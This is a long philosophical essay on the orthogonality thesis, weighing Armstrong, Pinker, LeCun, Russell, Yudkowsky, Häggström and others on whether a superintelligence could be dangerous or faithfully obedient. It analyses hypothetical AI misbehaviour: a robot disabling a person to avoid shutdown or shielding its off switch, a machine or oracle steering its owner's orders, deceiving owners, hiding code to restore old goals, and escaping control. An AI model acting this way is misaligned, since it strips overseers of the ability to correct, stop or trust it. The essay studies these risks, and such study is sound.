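### An oracle with a paperclip maker attached

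Accepting the hope also commits a person to the thesis. Armstrong argues that if the orthogonality thesis is wrong, nobody could build a superintelligent oracle that accurately told people the likely results of their decisions. If somebody did build one, they could connect it to a human-level AI whose goal was to make paperclips. That AI could use the oracle to predict the result of each of its options and choose the one that produced the most paperclips. Together, the two machines would be a superintelligence with that goal. The same would work for any other goal a human-level AI could have. Anyone who thinks that a superintelligence could never have one of these goals must therefore think that such oracles are impossible.

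A human-level AI could use an oracle that only predicts results to find plans better than any it could think of itself, without understanding why they work. Which plan would produce the most paperclips is a question of fact, so the oracle can answer it, even if it can only say "yes" or "no". The AI could number a million possible plans and ask whether the best one is in the first half of the list, then whether it is in the first half of what remains, and so on. It would have the best plan after 20 questions, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. If it considered every plan that fits into 1,000 characters, at eight bits per character, it would need about 8,000 questions.

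Armstrong finds it very odd to deny the orthogonality thesis. Any superintelligence has to predict the results of its actions and choose among them. Someone who denies the thesis has to say that only machines with certain goals can have this general skill, and that a machine would lose it if its goals changed.

A critic who expects a wise mind to give up paperclips can reply that the combined system contains no wise mind, since the human-level AI that wants paperclips doesn't understand enough and the oracle doesn't want anything. Armstrong is willing to treat committees and corporations as agents when they act like agents, and that seems right for predicting what the system would do with the world's steel. But the argument gives less support to the claim that one mind could understand everything the oracle knows and still want paperclips.

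### Refusals, goals that nobody could state, and steering

Armstrong's argument also assumes that the oracle will answer anything. Suppose it refuses every question whose answer it expects someone to use to hurt people. Connecting it to an AI that wanted a massacre would then make that AI no better at carrying one out. Someone could therefore hope for an adviser like this and consistently deny that a superintelligence could want a massacre, but they would have to explain the refusals. If the designers chose to add them, they could have left them out, and Armstrong's argument would apply to the version without them. The refusals block the argument only if every oracle of such ability would refuse no matter how people designed it, which amounts to denying separability.

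An adviser that refuses also doesn't quite fit the hope for AI that only supplies means, because the owner's ends no longer settle what happens when it refuses. That may be a good thing, and the limits may reflect the ends of other people, such as legislators, but Simon's gun for hire would have no such limits.

The hope supports the orthogonality thesis only for goals that somebody could convey, and some goals are too complicated for a principal to state. A person who dictated 10,000 words a day for fifty years would produce about 180 million words, which fit on a small memory card. Armstrong's example of a goal too complex for any agent to have would take five planets' worth of material to describe. A superintelligence could perhaps have goals between these two sizes that no person could put into an order, and a perfectly obedient machine would be no evidence that agents with those goals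 could exist. Most goals fall in this range, because each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible descriptions. Armstrong's claim about human-level machines has a similar limit, since he thinks people could almost certainly build one with any goal that a human being can understand. The goals people can convey still include making paperclips and counting sand, so this limit should not reassure anyone worried by Bostrom's examples.

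The possibility of steering makes a bigger difference, because an obedient machine may have a reason to influence the orders it gets. Suppose the owner is about to order 100 pumps, and line 1 has a 0.9 probability of delivering them. A remark about the price of steel would lead the owner to order ten instead, and the machine has ten in stock. Given the goal of carrying out the orders it receives, the machine succeeds with probability 0.9 by keeping quiet and 1 by making the remark.

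So the obedience that follows from the orthogonality thesis may not be the obedience people hoped for. They need a machine that serves the wishes its principal would have if the machine didn't interfere. This is hard to define, because an honest answer to the owner's question about steel could also change the order. The formal work on shutdown shows how easily attempts to write such a goal as a utility function go wrong. Faithful service may turn out to be a limit on how an agent may pursue its goals, or a pattern of preferences with gaps like the one Thornley proposes, rather than a goal about outcomes. The thesis would then not cover it, and someone could accept that a superintelligence might want any outcome and still doubt that a faithful superintelligence is possible.

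Human beings give some reason to think that an agent can help others pursue their ends without steering the result toward its own. A good interpreter at a negotiation could easily influence the result by slightly changing a few words, but doesn't. If a person can serve someone in this way, then by Armstrong's argument from digital copies of human brains, a machine of human ability could too. Nobody has shown that greater ability would make this impossible.

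Steering is also a problem for the argument from oracles. An oracle that told only truths could still choose which truths to emphasise, and might lead the paperclip AI to serve a purpose of the oracle's. The pair would then not be a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. Armstrong therefore needs an oracle that doesn't steer, as does anyone who hopes for an AI that only advises.

Those who accept only one of the two conclusions disagree about which kind of machine people will get, and they rarely appeal to any of these gaps.

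### Why Pinker, LeCun and Zador are not alarmed

Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, traces the fear of an AI takeover to a confusion between intelligence and motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal, he says, but "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence". He had made the same point in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015). Like Drexler, he blames the confusion on evolution, which gave humans both the ability to reason and a desire to dominate rivals and amass resources. In Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker credits the idea to Hume and says that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions". He adds that Russell probably agrees. Russell had traced the idea to Aristotle, who said that we deliberate about means,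 not ends.

In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker says that a machine designed by people could just as easily think like a shmoo. Shmoos are creatures in the comic strip *Li'l Abner* who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. This is the orthogonality thesis with a benevolent example, and "just as easily" ought to apply to unpleasant examples too. If intelligence doesn't by itself make a machine a conqueror, it doesn't make it a shmoo either, so its designers have to do that.

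Pinker therefore needs a premise about designers. He says that engineers develop AI in small steps, design it to satisfy many conditions at once, and test it before use, as they do with other technology. In rich countries, death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since the early twentieth century, because governments and engineers learned from accidents and changed their designs. He advises against building a malevolent computer that nobody could switch off.

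The accident record is good evidence that societies can make dangerous technology safe when failures are visible and most people survive them. It is weaker evidence about faults that testing doesn't reveal. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 uses, a thousand independent tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. A machine that behaved well only because doing so benefited it, like Bostrom's agent that calculates pi, might pass every test that people could safely run. Pinker also says that an AI without human cooperation would be a powerless brain in a vat. That is true of a machine in a laboratory, but people who find a machine useful will already be cooperating with it.

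Another of Pinker's arguments is in tension with the hope. In Harvard Gazette's *Will ChatGPT supplant us as writers, thinkers?* (2023), he said that artificial general intelligence is an incoherent idea, since intelligence is a set of methods for solving particular problems in particular worlds, and there are "as many intelligences as there are goals and worlds". If so, there may be no general planner that could take on any goal, and no single machine could serve all human ends. People could still have a collection of specialised machines, rather like Drexler's services. Pinker pointed out in 2018 that the slightest change in the scoring rules would make a game-playing program fail. General-purpose language models, which handle many kinds of task that nobody trained them on separately, have since made that evidence much weaker.

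In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (*Scientific American*, 2019), LeCun and Zador argue that intelligence provides the means to a goal, not the goal itself, and no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. They point to orangutans, which are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants, which cooperate closely without clear hierarchies. Because AI systems never went through natural selection, they say, "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it". They do worry about weapons and lost jobs. They imagine that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a world war, but say the robots would still be under human command.

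Intelligence can serve the goals people set, but that doesn't show that it will. For that, people would have to choose goals that they still liked once a very capable machine was pursuing them. The machine would have to end up with exactly those goals. It would also have to lack any instrumental reason to resist its owners, whether or not it had a survival instinct. LeCun and Zador mention Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, that a robot may not harm a human being. But someone would have to define harm and get the rule into the machine, and their point about evolution shows only that the machine wouldn't already have a competing instinct.

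### An argument about a coffee robot

LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where other researchers disputed it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the discussion. Russell replied with a toy model of his coffee robot, which is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, but it has a button that disables the person. If the coffee is worth 1 and the person would switch the robot off with probability *p*, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. The robot therefore presses the button for any *p* above 0, even without a survival instinct.

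Zador asked why anyone should think that attacking the person was the best solution, since other people would retaliate. In the model, if pressing the button has a probability *r* of getting the robot destroyed, then pressing it scores 1 − *r*. If *r* is 5% and *p* is 1%, the robot leaves the person alone. Zador added that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. Zador gives a good reason not to expect killer robots, but his force field would still leave the owner with no control over the machine.

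LeCun said that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, and compared it to building cars without brakes. In Russell's model, a safeguard can be a very small penalty. If the robot loses *h* for harming a person, pressing the button scores 1 − *h*, and any *h* larger than *p* is enough to deter it. But this penalty doesn't cover the force field, or telling the person that the switch is broken. Richard Mallah, another participant, objected that there are too many such exceptions to add each one to the objective, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before they get it right.

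LeCun's better answer was that designers don't need to foresee everything, because they can add new terms to the objective whenever bad behaviour appears. Parents and legislators do this for people, he said, and it should be easier with machines, since engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He said that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had later dropped time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people. The example seems to support both of them, since Facebook's engineers installed an objective they came to regret and were able to replace it. But the system had no way to anticipate the change or work against it. LeCun said that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous, and his answer has less force now that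 developers build agents that plan over many steps.

By the end, LeCun thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective and must do so when bad effects appear. He thought they perhaps disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing a very powerful system whose objective was bad and "(somehow) un-modifiable". Goal-content integrity could make an objective unmodifiable without anybody intending it, so LeCun's confidence depends on people noticing a mistake while they can still correct it.

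He also suggested that if a machine became too clever for people to set its objective, they could build a second, equally powerful machine to do so. He compared the second machine to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces images, for example, and another learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, the moderator, replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stays fixed while the other network trains against it, the other network ends up repeating the same output because it has found one that the judge scores highly. This is a serious objection to using a fixed judge, but it is less clear what would happen if the judge kept learning at the same rate as the other network.

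Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people could give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If the remaining 0.1% is a chance that everyone dies, that is about eight million expected deaths, so a person could agree with LeCun about the odds and still side with Russell about what to do. Bengio also worried that one careless or greedy person might deliberately release a dangerous AI. Better engineering would not remove this risk, and a machine that perfectly served whatever ends people set would make it worse.

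### Whether a paperclip maker would be stupid

Pinker also objects to the paperclip story on other grounds. He is quoted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* as saying that a system which pursued paperclips while oblivious to every other goal would be "artificially stupid". In a letter in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), he says that an AI with a single goal is certainly A but "not in the least bit I". He goes further in Quillette's *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), saying that an AI won't be truly intelligent unless people understand its workings well enough to make it respect their goals.

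All this is hard to reconcile with Pinker's claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence. If they are, having only one goal, or a bad one, can't make a machine less intelligent, and Pinker would have to call the paperclip maker an intelligent machine with a terrible goal.

Pinker's explanation is that intelligence consists in the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals, so this ability isn't an extra that engineers might forget to install. But a machine with one final goal needs that ability too, because it has to trade speed against reliability and steel against electricity. The planner described earlier, which counted a paperclip as 1 and a pump as *w*, had to compare 400 with 90*w*. If *w* is zero, the planner cares only about paperclips and does the same calculation without making any mistake. It can balance goals and lacks only the goals that Pinker would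 like it to balance.

Pinker also says that interpreting what a speaker means is part of intelligence, so an AI wouldn't flood a town because someone told it to maintain the water level behind a dam. A machine that misunderstood the order would be stupid. But a machine could understand that nobody wanted the flood and still cause it, just as a tax lawyer can understand what a legislature meant while looking for a way round it. If the machine's final goal is to maintain the water level, knowing what people intended doesn't by itself give it a reason to comply. Knowingly flooding the town would be stupid, as Pinker says, if its final goal were to do what people mean, but such a machine would already have the goal that the hope requires.

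He could be using "intelligent" to mean good at serving our goals. The paperclip maker is a stupid product in that sense, and he may use the word that way. But the problem remains, because a machine that is unintelligent in this sense could still be better than people at prediction and planning. Müller and Cannon suspect that the meaning of "intelligence" shifts in a similar way in the argument for the danger of AI.

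The strongest claim in his letter is that nobody would build such a machine. He says that even his food processor has a safety guard, and that no complex technology serves one goal regardless of all other consequences. This claim about manufacturers fits well with his view that goals come from outside. But it has to cover goals that go wrong by accident as well as goals that no sensible person would choose.

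Pinker thinks morality follows from reason once people have certain concerns. In *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong* (Marchese, 2021), he calls values neither rational nor irrational, but argues that anyone who cares about their own well-being, depends on how others act and can communicate with them is committed to something like the golden rule. His reason is that no logical difference between "me" and "you" would let one person claim special treatment. This argument would not give a paperclip maker a reason to be kind, since it may care about its own well-being only as a means to paperclips. It has a reason to treat people well while it needs them, but that reason weakens as it becomes able to do without them.

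### Why Yudkowsky and Soares think obedience is hard

Yudkowsky accepts that an obedient or benevolent superintelligence could exist. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* he guesses that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with the methods that worked. He thinks they will fail without it, partly because they have to succeed on the first attempt dangerous enough to kill them.

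Yudkowsky and Soares give two main reasons to expect failure. One is that training doesn't reliably produce the goal its trainers intend. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to evolution, which gave human beings a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that taste sweet but supply almost no energy. Similarly, a machine that learned to please its trainers might come to want whatever accompanied their approval during training, and with more power it might find a way to get that without them.

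The other reason is that Yudkowsky thinks obedience conflicts with what makes a general planner good at planning. In *AGI Ruin* he compares teaching such a system to accept shutdown with training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer that 222 plus 222 is 555. The wrong answer doesn't fit with anything else the system has learned.

This comparison is in tension with Yudkowsky's own strong form of the orthogonality thesis, according to which an agent need not be twisted or inefficient to have a given goal. If obedience is a goal like any other, an obedient superintelligence should be no more unnatural than one that wants paperclips. Yudkowsky can reply that paperclips are an outcome, while accepting correction means letting someone else change which outcomes one pursues. That distinction is plausible, but it implies that obedience isn't an ordinary goal, so one could accept the thesis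 and still reject the hope. Someone who thinks obedience is an ordinary goal, as Harms seems to, can use the thesis against Yudkowsky and argue that an obedient agent would keep its goal as firmly as the paperclip maker keeps its own.

The comparison with sweeteners is more damaging to LeCun's position, because it doesn't depend on whether obedience is unnatural. It explains how careful, intelligent people could install the wrong goal. LeCun could accept this and still expect people to correct the machine afterwards. If each attempt to give a superintelligence the intended goal has a 10% chance of success, people who can switch off every failure and try again have a 99% chance of succeeding within 44 attempts. If they can't recover from the first failure, their chance is 10%. Two people could therefore agree about how hard the engineering is but make opposite forecasts, because only one of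 them expects failures to be recoverable.

Russell and Drexler expect trouble from only some designs. In his exchange with LeCun, Russell again blamed fixed objectives and added that the uncertain machines he favours should avoid disturbing things whose value to people is unclear.

Some people reject both conclusions. Armstrong mentions András Kornai, who builds on the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent is rationally bound to respect the freedom and well-being of other agents. If a sufficiently intelligent machine had to act on this principle, it would not kill people to make paperclips or obey a cruel order. It could advise a decent person very well, but it would not leave the choice of ends entirely to people.

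The four positions below concern the machines people are likely to build. "Fear" means expecting that a superintelligence with a dangerous goal is a serious prospect, and "hope" means expecting that people can get one that serves their ends.

| Position | What it adds to separability | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Both fear and hope | People can build a faithful servant, but only by avoiding certain designs, such as a single agent with a fixed, open-ended objective | Russell, Drexler |
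| Fear only | Present methods will not produce the intended goal, and a superintelligence with the wrong goal will not give people another chance | Yudkowsky, Soares |
| Hope only | People will choose sensible goals, test their machines and correct mistakes while they still can | Pinker, LeCun, Zador |
| Neither | Nothing, because it rejects separability: a sufficiently intelligent machine would give up cruel goals and refuse cruel orders | Kornai, following Gewirth |

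## Whether the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses

Müller and Cannon think, much as Pinker seemed to, that the people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. They reduce the case for alarm to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that AI could wipe out humanity. They accept both premises on a charitable reading, but think that this reading gives "intelligence" a different meaning in each, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

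In the premise about control, a superintelligence is a mind like ours with greater abilities of every kind. They take this sense from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and call it general intelligence. In the premise about goals, intelligence is only skill at reaching a goal that someone else has fixed, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. They call this instrumental intelligence. To the objection that general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, they reply that the orthogonality thesis would then be true of only one part of a general mind, which leaves room for another part to judge the goal.

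### The soldier, the general and the Go program

The argument could still work if the word had the same meaning in both premises, so Müller and Cannon try each meaning in turn.

They begin with general intelligence. People, who have it, sometimes think about their goals, decide that they were mistaken and change them. Someone raised to count grains of sand could reflect on this and stop. A mind that exceeded ours in nearly every domain should be able to do the same, so the orthogonality thesis would need substantial new arguments.

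Müller and Cannon then try instrumental intelligence. Programs already play chess and Go better than any human and threaten nobody. They explain this by saying that such a program never leaves its frame, meaning the things it treats as relevant to its problem. A chess program has no information about anything beyond the 64 squares, not even what the pieces look like. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro imagined a chess machine that worked out that more computing power, a supply of electricity and its own survival would help it play better. That machine could be dangerous, but only because it has started reasoning about things outside chess. Human players also think beyond the game. An adult playing against a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

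Müller and Cannon compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. He may have to think hard, but his problem stays roughly the same, which is to fight and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, because different things matter as the battle changes, and she may realise it is better to lose the battle to win the war. In their view, an AI that could escape human control would have to think like the general, and they ask why a mind that can redefine its problem would be unable to reconsider its goal.

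Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary Go program, AlphaGo+++, which is vastly better than the real AlphaGo. For the existential risk argument to work, the program must have some thoughts, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and that it should kill all humans to improve its chances, but never others, such as "Some goals are better than others" or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They call this line arbitrary. They allow that there may be a continuum between the two kinds of intelligence, and that some technical design might fall in the middle, but they don't pursue this.

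### Two repairs

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions that might save the argument. One is relativism, the view that any goal is as good as any other. If relativism is true, people who think they are reflecting on their final goals are mistaken, and a superintelligence could not reflect on its final goals either. Müller and Cannon object that people who warn of extinction would then be saying only that it is bad in their own ethics, and could not discuss the matter with someone who welcomed it.

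The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls this a straw man. He is very sceptical about objective moral truths, yet he discusses the pros and cons of ethical positions almost every day. He seems right that the warning needs only an audience that prefers not to die, not an objective standard. People who share that preference can argue about almost everything else.

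The other repair is to suppose that a machine could see that its goal was wrong but have no motivation to act on this. Müller and Cannon doubt whether such insight is possible without motivation. They also ask whether a superintelligence could lack motivation altogether, and whether it would be dangerous if it did. They think anyone who adopts this repair no longer needs the orthogonality thesis.

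Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, replies that the thesis is about final goals, not moral understanding. A superintelligence might therefore write the best ethics papers in the world and still not care what it ought to do. If so, the second repair only spells out something the thesis already allowed. The worry about a machine with no motivation also disappears, because the paperclip maker is strongly motivated to make paperclips.

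### What a machine can consider and what it can conclude

Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could think about its final goals, since by definition it could do whatever we can. But he argues that the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence in both premises. He can hardly think of an aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. Even the general's decision to withdraw is a choice of means, because she gives up the battle to win the war.

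He argues that if something prompted the paperclip maker to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it could judge only by its present goal, so it would usually keep that goal. This is the reasoning behind goal-content integrity.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow standard and see that ecosystems mattered more. Häggström answered that a machine that did this would never have had the goal of maximising paperclips. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This keeps the definition of a final goal consistent, but engineers can't use it to work out which of the two machines they have built. Häggström admits the answer is a little circular, because it assumes a machine can have a stable final goal of this kind.

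His reply to the two lists of thoughts is more persuasive. He distinguishes being able to consider whether a proposition is true from being able to conclude that it is. A superintelligence could consider every item on both lists. But greater intelligence can make some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. Whether the Go program could conclude that killing everyone has negative utility depends on what "negative utility" means. If it means fewer games won, the proposition is false when everything else is equal, and a very intelligent program would see that.

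Applying this distinction to more of the listed thoughts shows that some supposedly inaccessible thoughts are not difficult for such a program.

| Thought | Müller and Cannon's list | What a program that wants only to win at Go could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| It cannot win if someone turns it off | Accessible | True |
| World domination may cause suffering | Not accessible | True, but this gives it no reason to hold back |
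| Killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal | Not accessible | False, if utility means games won |
| Some goals are better than others | Not accessible | True, since a program that wants to win at Go will win more games of Go than one that wants to lose |

The line between the lists is therefore less arbitrary than it looks. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can realise what is relevant would fail to realise that reflecting on its goals is relevant. But things are relevant only in relation to some purpose. Electricity is relevant to winning at Go, but whether Go is worth playing usually isn't.

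If "better" had a meaning independent of anyone's goals, the program might have to conclude that another goal was better than its own. Häggström points out that this would not be enough to make it change its goal. If "wrong" meant "against the Ten Commandments", the program could agree that killing people was wrong but still care about Go instead. It would change only if moral truths existed, if intelligence were enough to discover them, and if knowing them compelled a thinker to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that it is true.

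### Why people change their goals

Müller and Cannon can still point out that human beings, the only general intelligences they know, sometimes revise their goals and act accordingly. Häggström suggests that people may do this because they are confused. They don't know clearly what their final goals are, or whether they have any, so they try out different lives until one suits them, and other people easily influence them. A paperclip maker would know exactly what its final goal was. Häggström says the closest human equivalent is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin.

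Häggström's comparison with addiction may not help his case much, since most people would say that an addict's judgement is impaired. But he needs only the claim that a mind can be very good at finding means while its goal stays fixed, and addicts can be resourceful.

Dung offers a different explanation. If people's final goals are basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, then people don't revise their final goals either. A hunger striker is still hungry, so in that sense her drive is fixed, but she acts against it because she cares about something else. A machine with only one final goal would have nothing to set against it. Dung's answer therefore works for such a machine, but less well for one with many goals, which a machine would need in order to resemble us.

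### Changing a goal for the sake of the old one

Häggström allows an exception. Suppose a more powerful machine that values ecosystems captures the paperclip maker and can read its goal in its code. If the paperclip maker refuses to adopt the captor's goal, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it agrees, the captor will create and maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip maker rewrites its goal. Häggström says the example works on both classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not on functional decision theory, a newer and controversial theory developed partly to resist this sort of blackmail.

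Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that less extreme pressures could have the same effect. They say most such changes would occur under three conditions: the machine expects the change to serve its old goal, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal.

Suppose the factory's steel supplier will deliver today only if it trusts the machine to pay tomorrow. With the steel the machine can make 90 pumps, and paying will use up resources worth 20 pumps. Once it has the steel, it ends up with 70 pumps if it pays and 90 if it doesn't, so a machine that counts only pumps won't pay. The supplier foresees this and doesn't deliver. The machine could instead rewrite its goal so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 30 pumps, and let the supplier inspect the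 code. Not paying would then score 60, and paying would score 70. The supplier delivers, and the machine makes 70 pumps instead of none.

Miller and colleagues tell a story in which humanity survives because a paperclip maker changes its own goal. The machine expects its programmers to turn it off and knows that they wouldn't believe a promise to care about them. So it actually changes its goal, first to give weight to the programmers' desires and then to the flourishing of humanity. By the time it could turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. The story depends on the programmers being able to see the machine's goal. They would also have to worry that it had hidden code that would later restore its old goal.

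They count such cases against the orthogonality thesis because a more intelligent machine would understand game theory better, so its goal would depend on its intelligence. But they distinguish a strong version of the thesis, on which almost any goal can be combined with almost any level of intelligence in any environment, from a weak version, on which each combination is possible in some environment. Their examples refute only the strong version. Bostrom claims only that the combinations are possible in principle, which is closer to the weak version. They also say the full thesis applies to a machine so powerful that it needn't worry about how others treat it, and this is the machine Bostrom fears most.

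Each of these machines changes its goal because the change serves the old goal, not because it discovers that the old goal was worthless, so the cases support Häggström's view that a machine judges a change of goal by the goal it already has. But a series of such changes can lead to a result that is bad by the standard of the original goal. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maker and a thumbtack maker form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives both products equal weight. Then a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their new standard the extra thumbtacks outweigh the lost paperclips, so they agree, and the former paperclip maker now wants paperclips to disappear. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that no later one would leave it worse off by its original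 standard.

### A goal that changes as the machine learns

The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a machine could abandon its final goal without anyone pressing it to. Engineers call a machine autonomous if it can work without guidance, but Totschnig uses a more demanding sense, taken from Kant, in which a fully autonomous agent decides for itself what its goal will be. He thinks the argument for goal-content integrity wrongly assumes that an agent's goal is entirely separate from its understanding of the world, and he gives two ways in which the goal depends on that understanding.

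One problem is what the goal means. Totschnig borrows an example from the philosopher Steve Petersen, who asks whether something shaped like a paperclip still counts as one if the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. A machine that decides it doesn't count will not turn the universe into such objects. Engineers could try to avoid the question by specifying an alloy and a shape, but technical terms also depend on theories. The definition of a metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and a second. If a theory turns out to be wrong, the machine has to reinterpret the goal or give it up, as we would if someone from the eighteenth century had left us instructions about phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released.

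Totschnig's other argument is that a general intelligence would understand what goals are, including that a goal gets its force from some value it is meant to further. It would therefore see that a goal without such a basis is "irrelevant and moot", and would adopt only goals that seemed valid in light of values it recognised.

This second argument, which he regards as incontrovertible, is the weaker of the two. If every goal needs a value to support it, one can ask what supports the value. This restarts Simon's regress, which stops only if the machine accepts something without further support. Totschnig doesn't show that the machine couldn't accept making paperclips in this way. His argument also requires that believing a goal is groundless would make the machine drop it. Someone who accepts the Humean theory of motivation will say that the belief can't do this without a desire to pursue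 only well-grounded goals.

The argument about meaning doesn't have this problem, because the machine keeps its goal in name and changes only its idea of what would achieve it. But the argument is less reassuring than Totschnig suggests, because a machine that decided paperclips must be usable might keep only a supply of paper and a few people to clip it.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, a commentary on Totschnig, the computer scientist Louise Dennis gives a simpler reason why a machine's goal might change. No machine can have a perfect model of the world, so one that would never knowingly alter its goal might do so by accident. Real machines also take short cuts, such as settling for an action that is good enough, and a machine that doesn't always choose the action with the highest expected utility might sometimes alter its goal deliberately. These changes need not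 be improvements, so they are a reason to expect a machine's goals to be unstable, but not to expect them to become wiser.

### The dilemma for an AI that only supplies means

Totschnig observes that the belief in unchanging final goals leads people to fear a machine that relentlessly pursues an absurd goal and to hope for a servant that never tires or doubts. He concludes that both the fear of the paperclip maker and the hope for "a genie in a bottle" are unfounded.

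He reaches this conclusion from his own account of goals. Müller and Cannon aim their dilemma only at the fear, but one can apply it to the hope as well. An AI that stays within a fixed frame may be as docile as a chess program, because it can't think about its own survival or whether its orders make sense. For the same reason, it can take on very little. If it is scheduling production and the warehouse floods, it will go on scheduling. An AI that can run the factory for a year must be more like the general. It must notice the flood, decide whether to rescue the steel or the machinery, and perhaps give up a week's output to keep a customer. If its judgement of what matters extends to the owner's ends, it may decide that the factory shouldn't be making pumps at all. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) compared such a machine to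 a slave whose owner wants him to be both intelligent and obedient, and warned that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

People could avoid the dilemma by doing the general's job themselves and using machines only as soldiers, much as in Drexler's proposal for bounded services. Gwern's argument about delay suggests that this would put them at the greatest disadvantage in an emergency, when somebody has to redefine the problem every few minutes.

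Häggström's reply offers a way out that doesn't require people to do this, and anyone who uses it to defend the fear has to let others use it to defend the hope. The general can abandon a battle without deciding whether the country should be at war, because she judges each battle by an end the government has set. An AI could likewise rethink every task and judge its new plans by what the owner wants. It could consider whether pumps are worth making, report that most people think they aren't, and go on making them, since giving up the owner's goal wouldn't help achieve it. Such an AI might well question its orders, but it would do so on the owner's behalf, as a good employee does when an instruction would defeat its own purpose.

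But rescuing the argument this way gives up the safety of a fixed frame. A chess program doesn't deceive its owner, because it can't represent deception. Häggström's superintelligence can consider anything, including how to deceive its owner, so the owner is safe only if the superintelligence has the right final goal.

Häggström's ultimatum would also work on a faithful servant. Suppose the machine's goal is for its owner to get as many pumps as possible. A rival who could wreck the factory offers the owner 200 pumps a day for ever, instead of the usual 90, if the machine makes serving the rival its final goal. The machine will accept for the owner's sake, and the owner will get the pumps but lose control of the machine. A better servant would also count the owner's wish to stay in control, but a high enough offer might outweigh that wish. The designers could instead make the machine refuse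 all such offers, but Miller and colleagues note that this is hard to specify, because blackmail is difficult to distinguish precisely from ordinary bargaining. A barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays is also withholding something to get what they want.

Changes in meaning threaten the hope more than the fear. A machine may stop serving its owner if its idea of what the owner wants shifts slightly, whereas a slight shift in its idea of a paperclip makes people no safer. Dennis suggests that a machine could be both friendly and fully autonomous if people imposed values on it, but she adds that they would have to specify those values accurately.

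Häggström, crediting Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as moving through a space of possible goals until it settles. According to the orthogonality thesis, it could settle almost anywhere. If objective morality guides every sufficiently intelligent mind, it can settle in only one place. There might also be a moderate number of stable goals, in which case designers would have to find out which are good for people and start the machine close enough to one of those. In that case, the fear would be justified if even one stable goal was dangerous and a machine might plausibly drift towards it. The hope would require faithful service to be a stable goal, and it might not be, even if making paperclips was.

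## What follows if reason can judge ends

Häggström allows that every sufficiently intelligent mind might settle on the same moral goal. If so, neither the paperclip maker nor the perfectly obedient servant would last. People who expect this usually rely on moral rationalism, the view that reason alone can discover what morality requires. But moral rationalism by itself implies nothing about how a machine would behave. One can conclude that a superintelligence would act morally only by accepting all of Häggström's "Tall Order", which says that there are moral truths that reason can find, that a superintelligence would find them, and that finding them would move it more strongly than its other motives. Someone who relies on these claims to dismiss the paperclip maker can't also expect a superintelligence that does whatever its owner asks, since the same discoveries would lead it to refuse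 a cruel order.

Humeans doubt that moral beliefs alone would motivate a machine. Sinhababu argues in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is already among its premises. On this view, a machine that wants pumps can reason its way to wanting steel, but not to wanting justice unless it already wants something that justice would serve.

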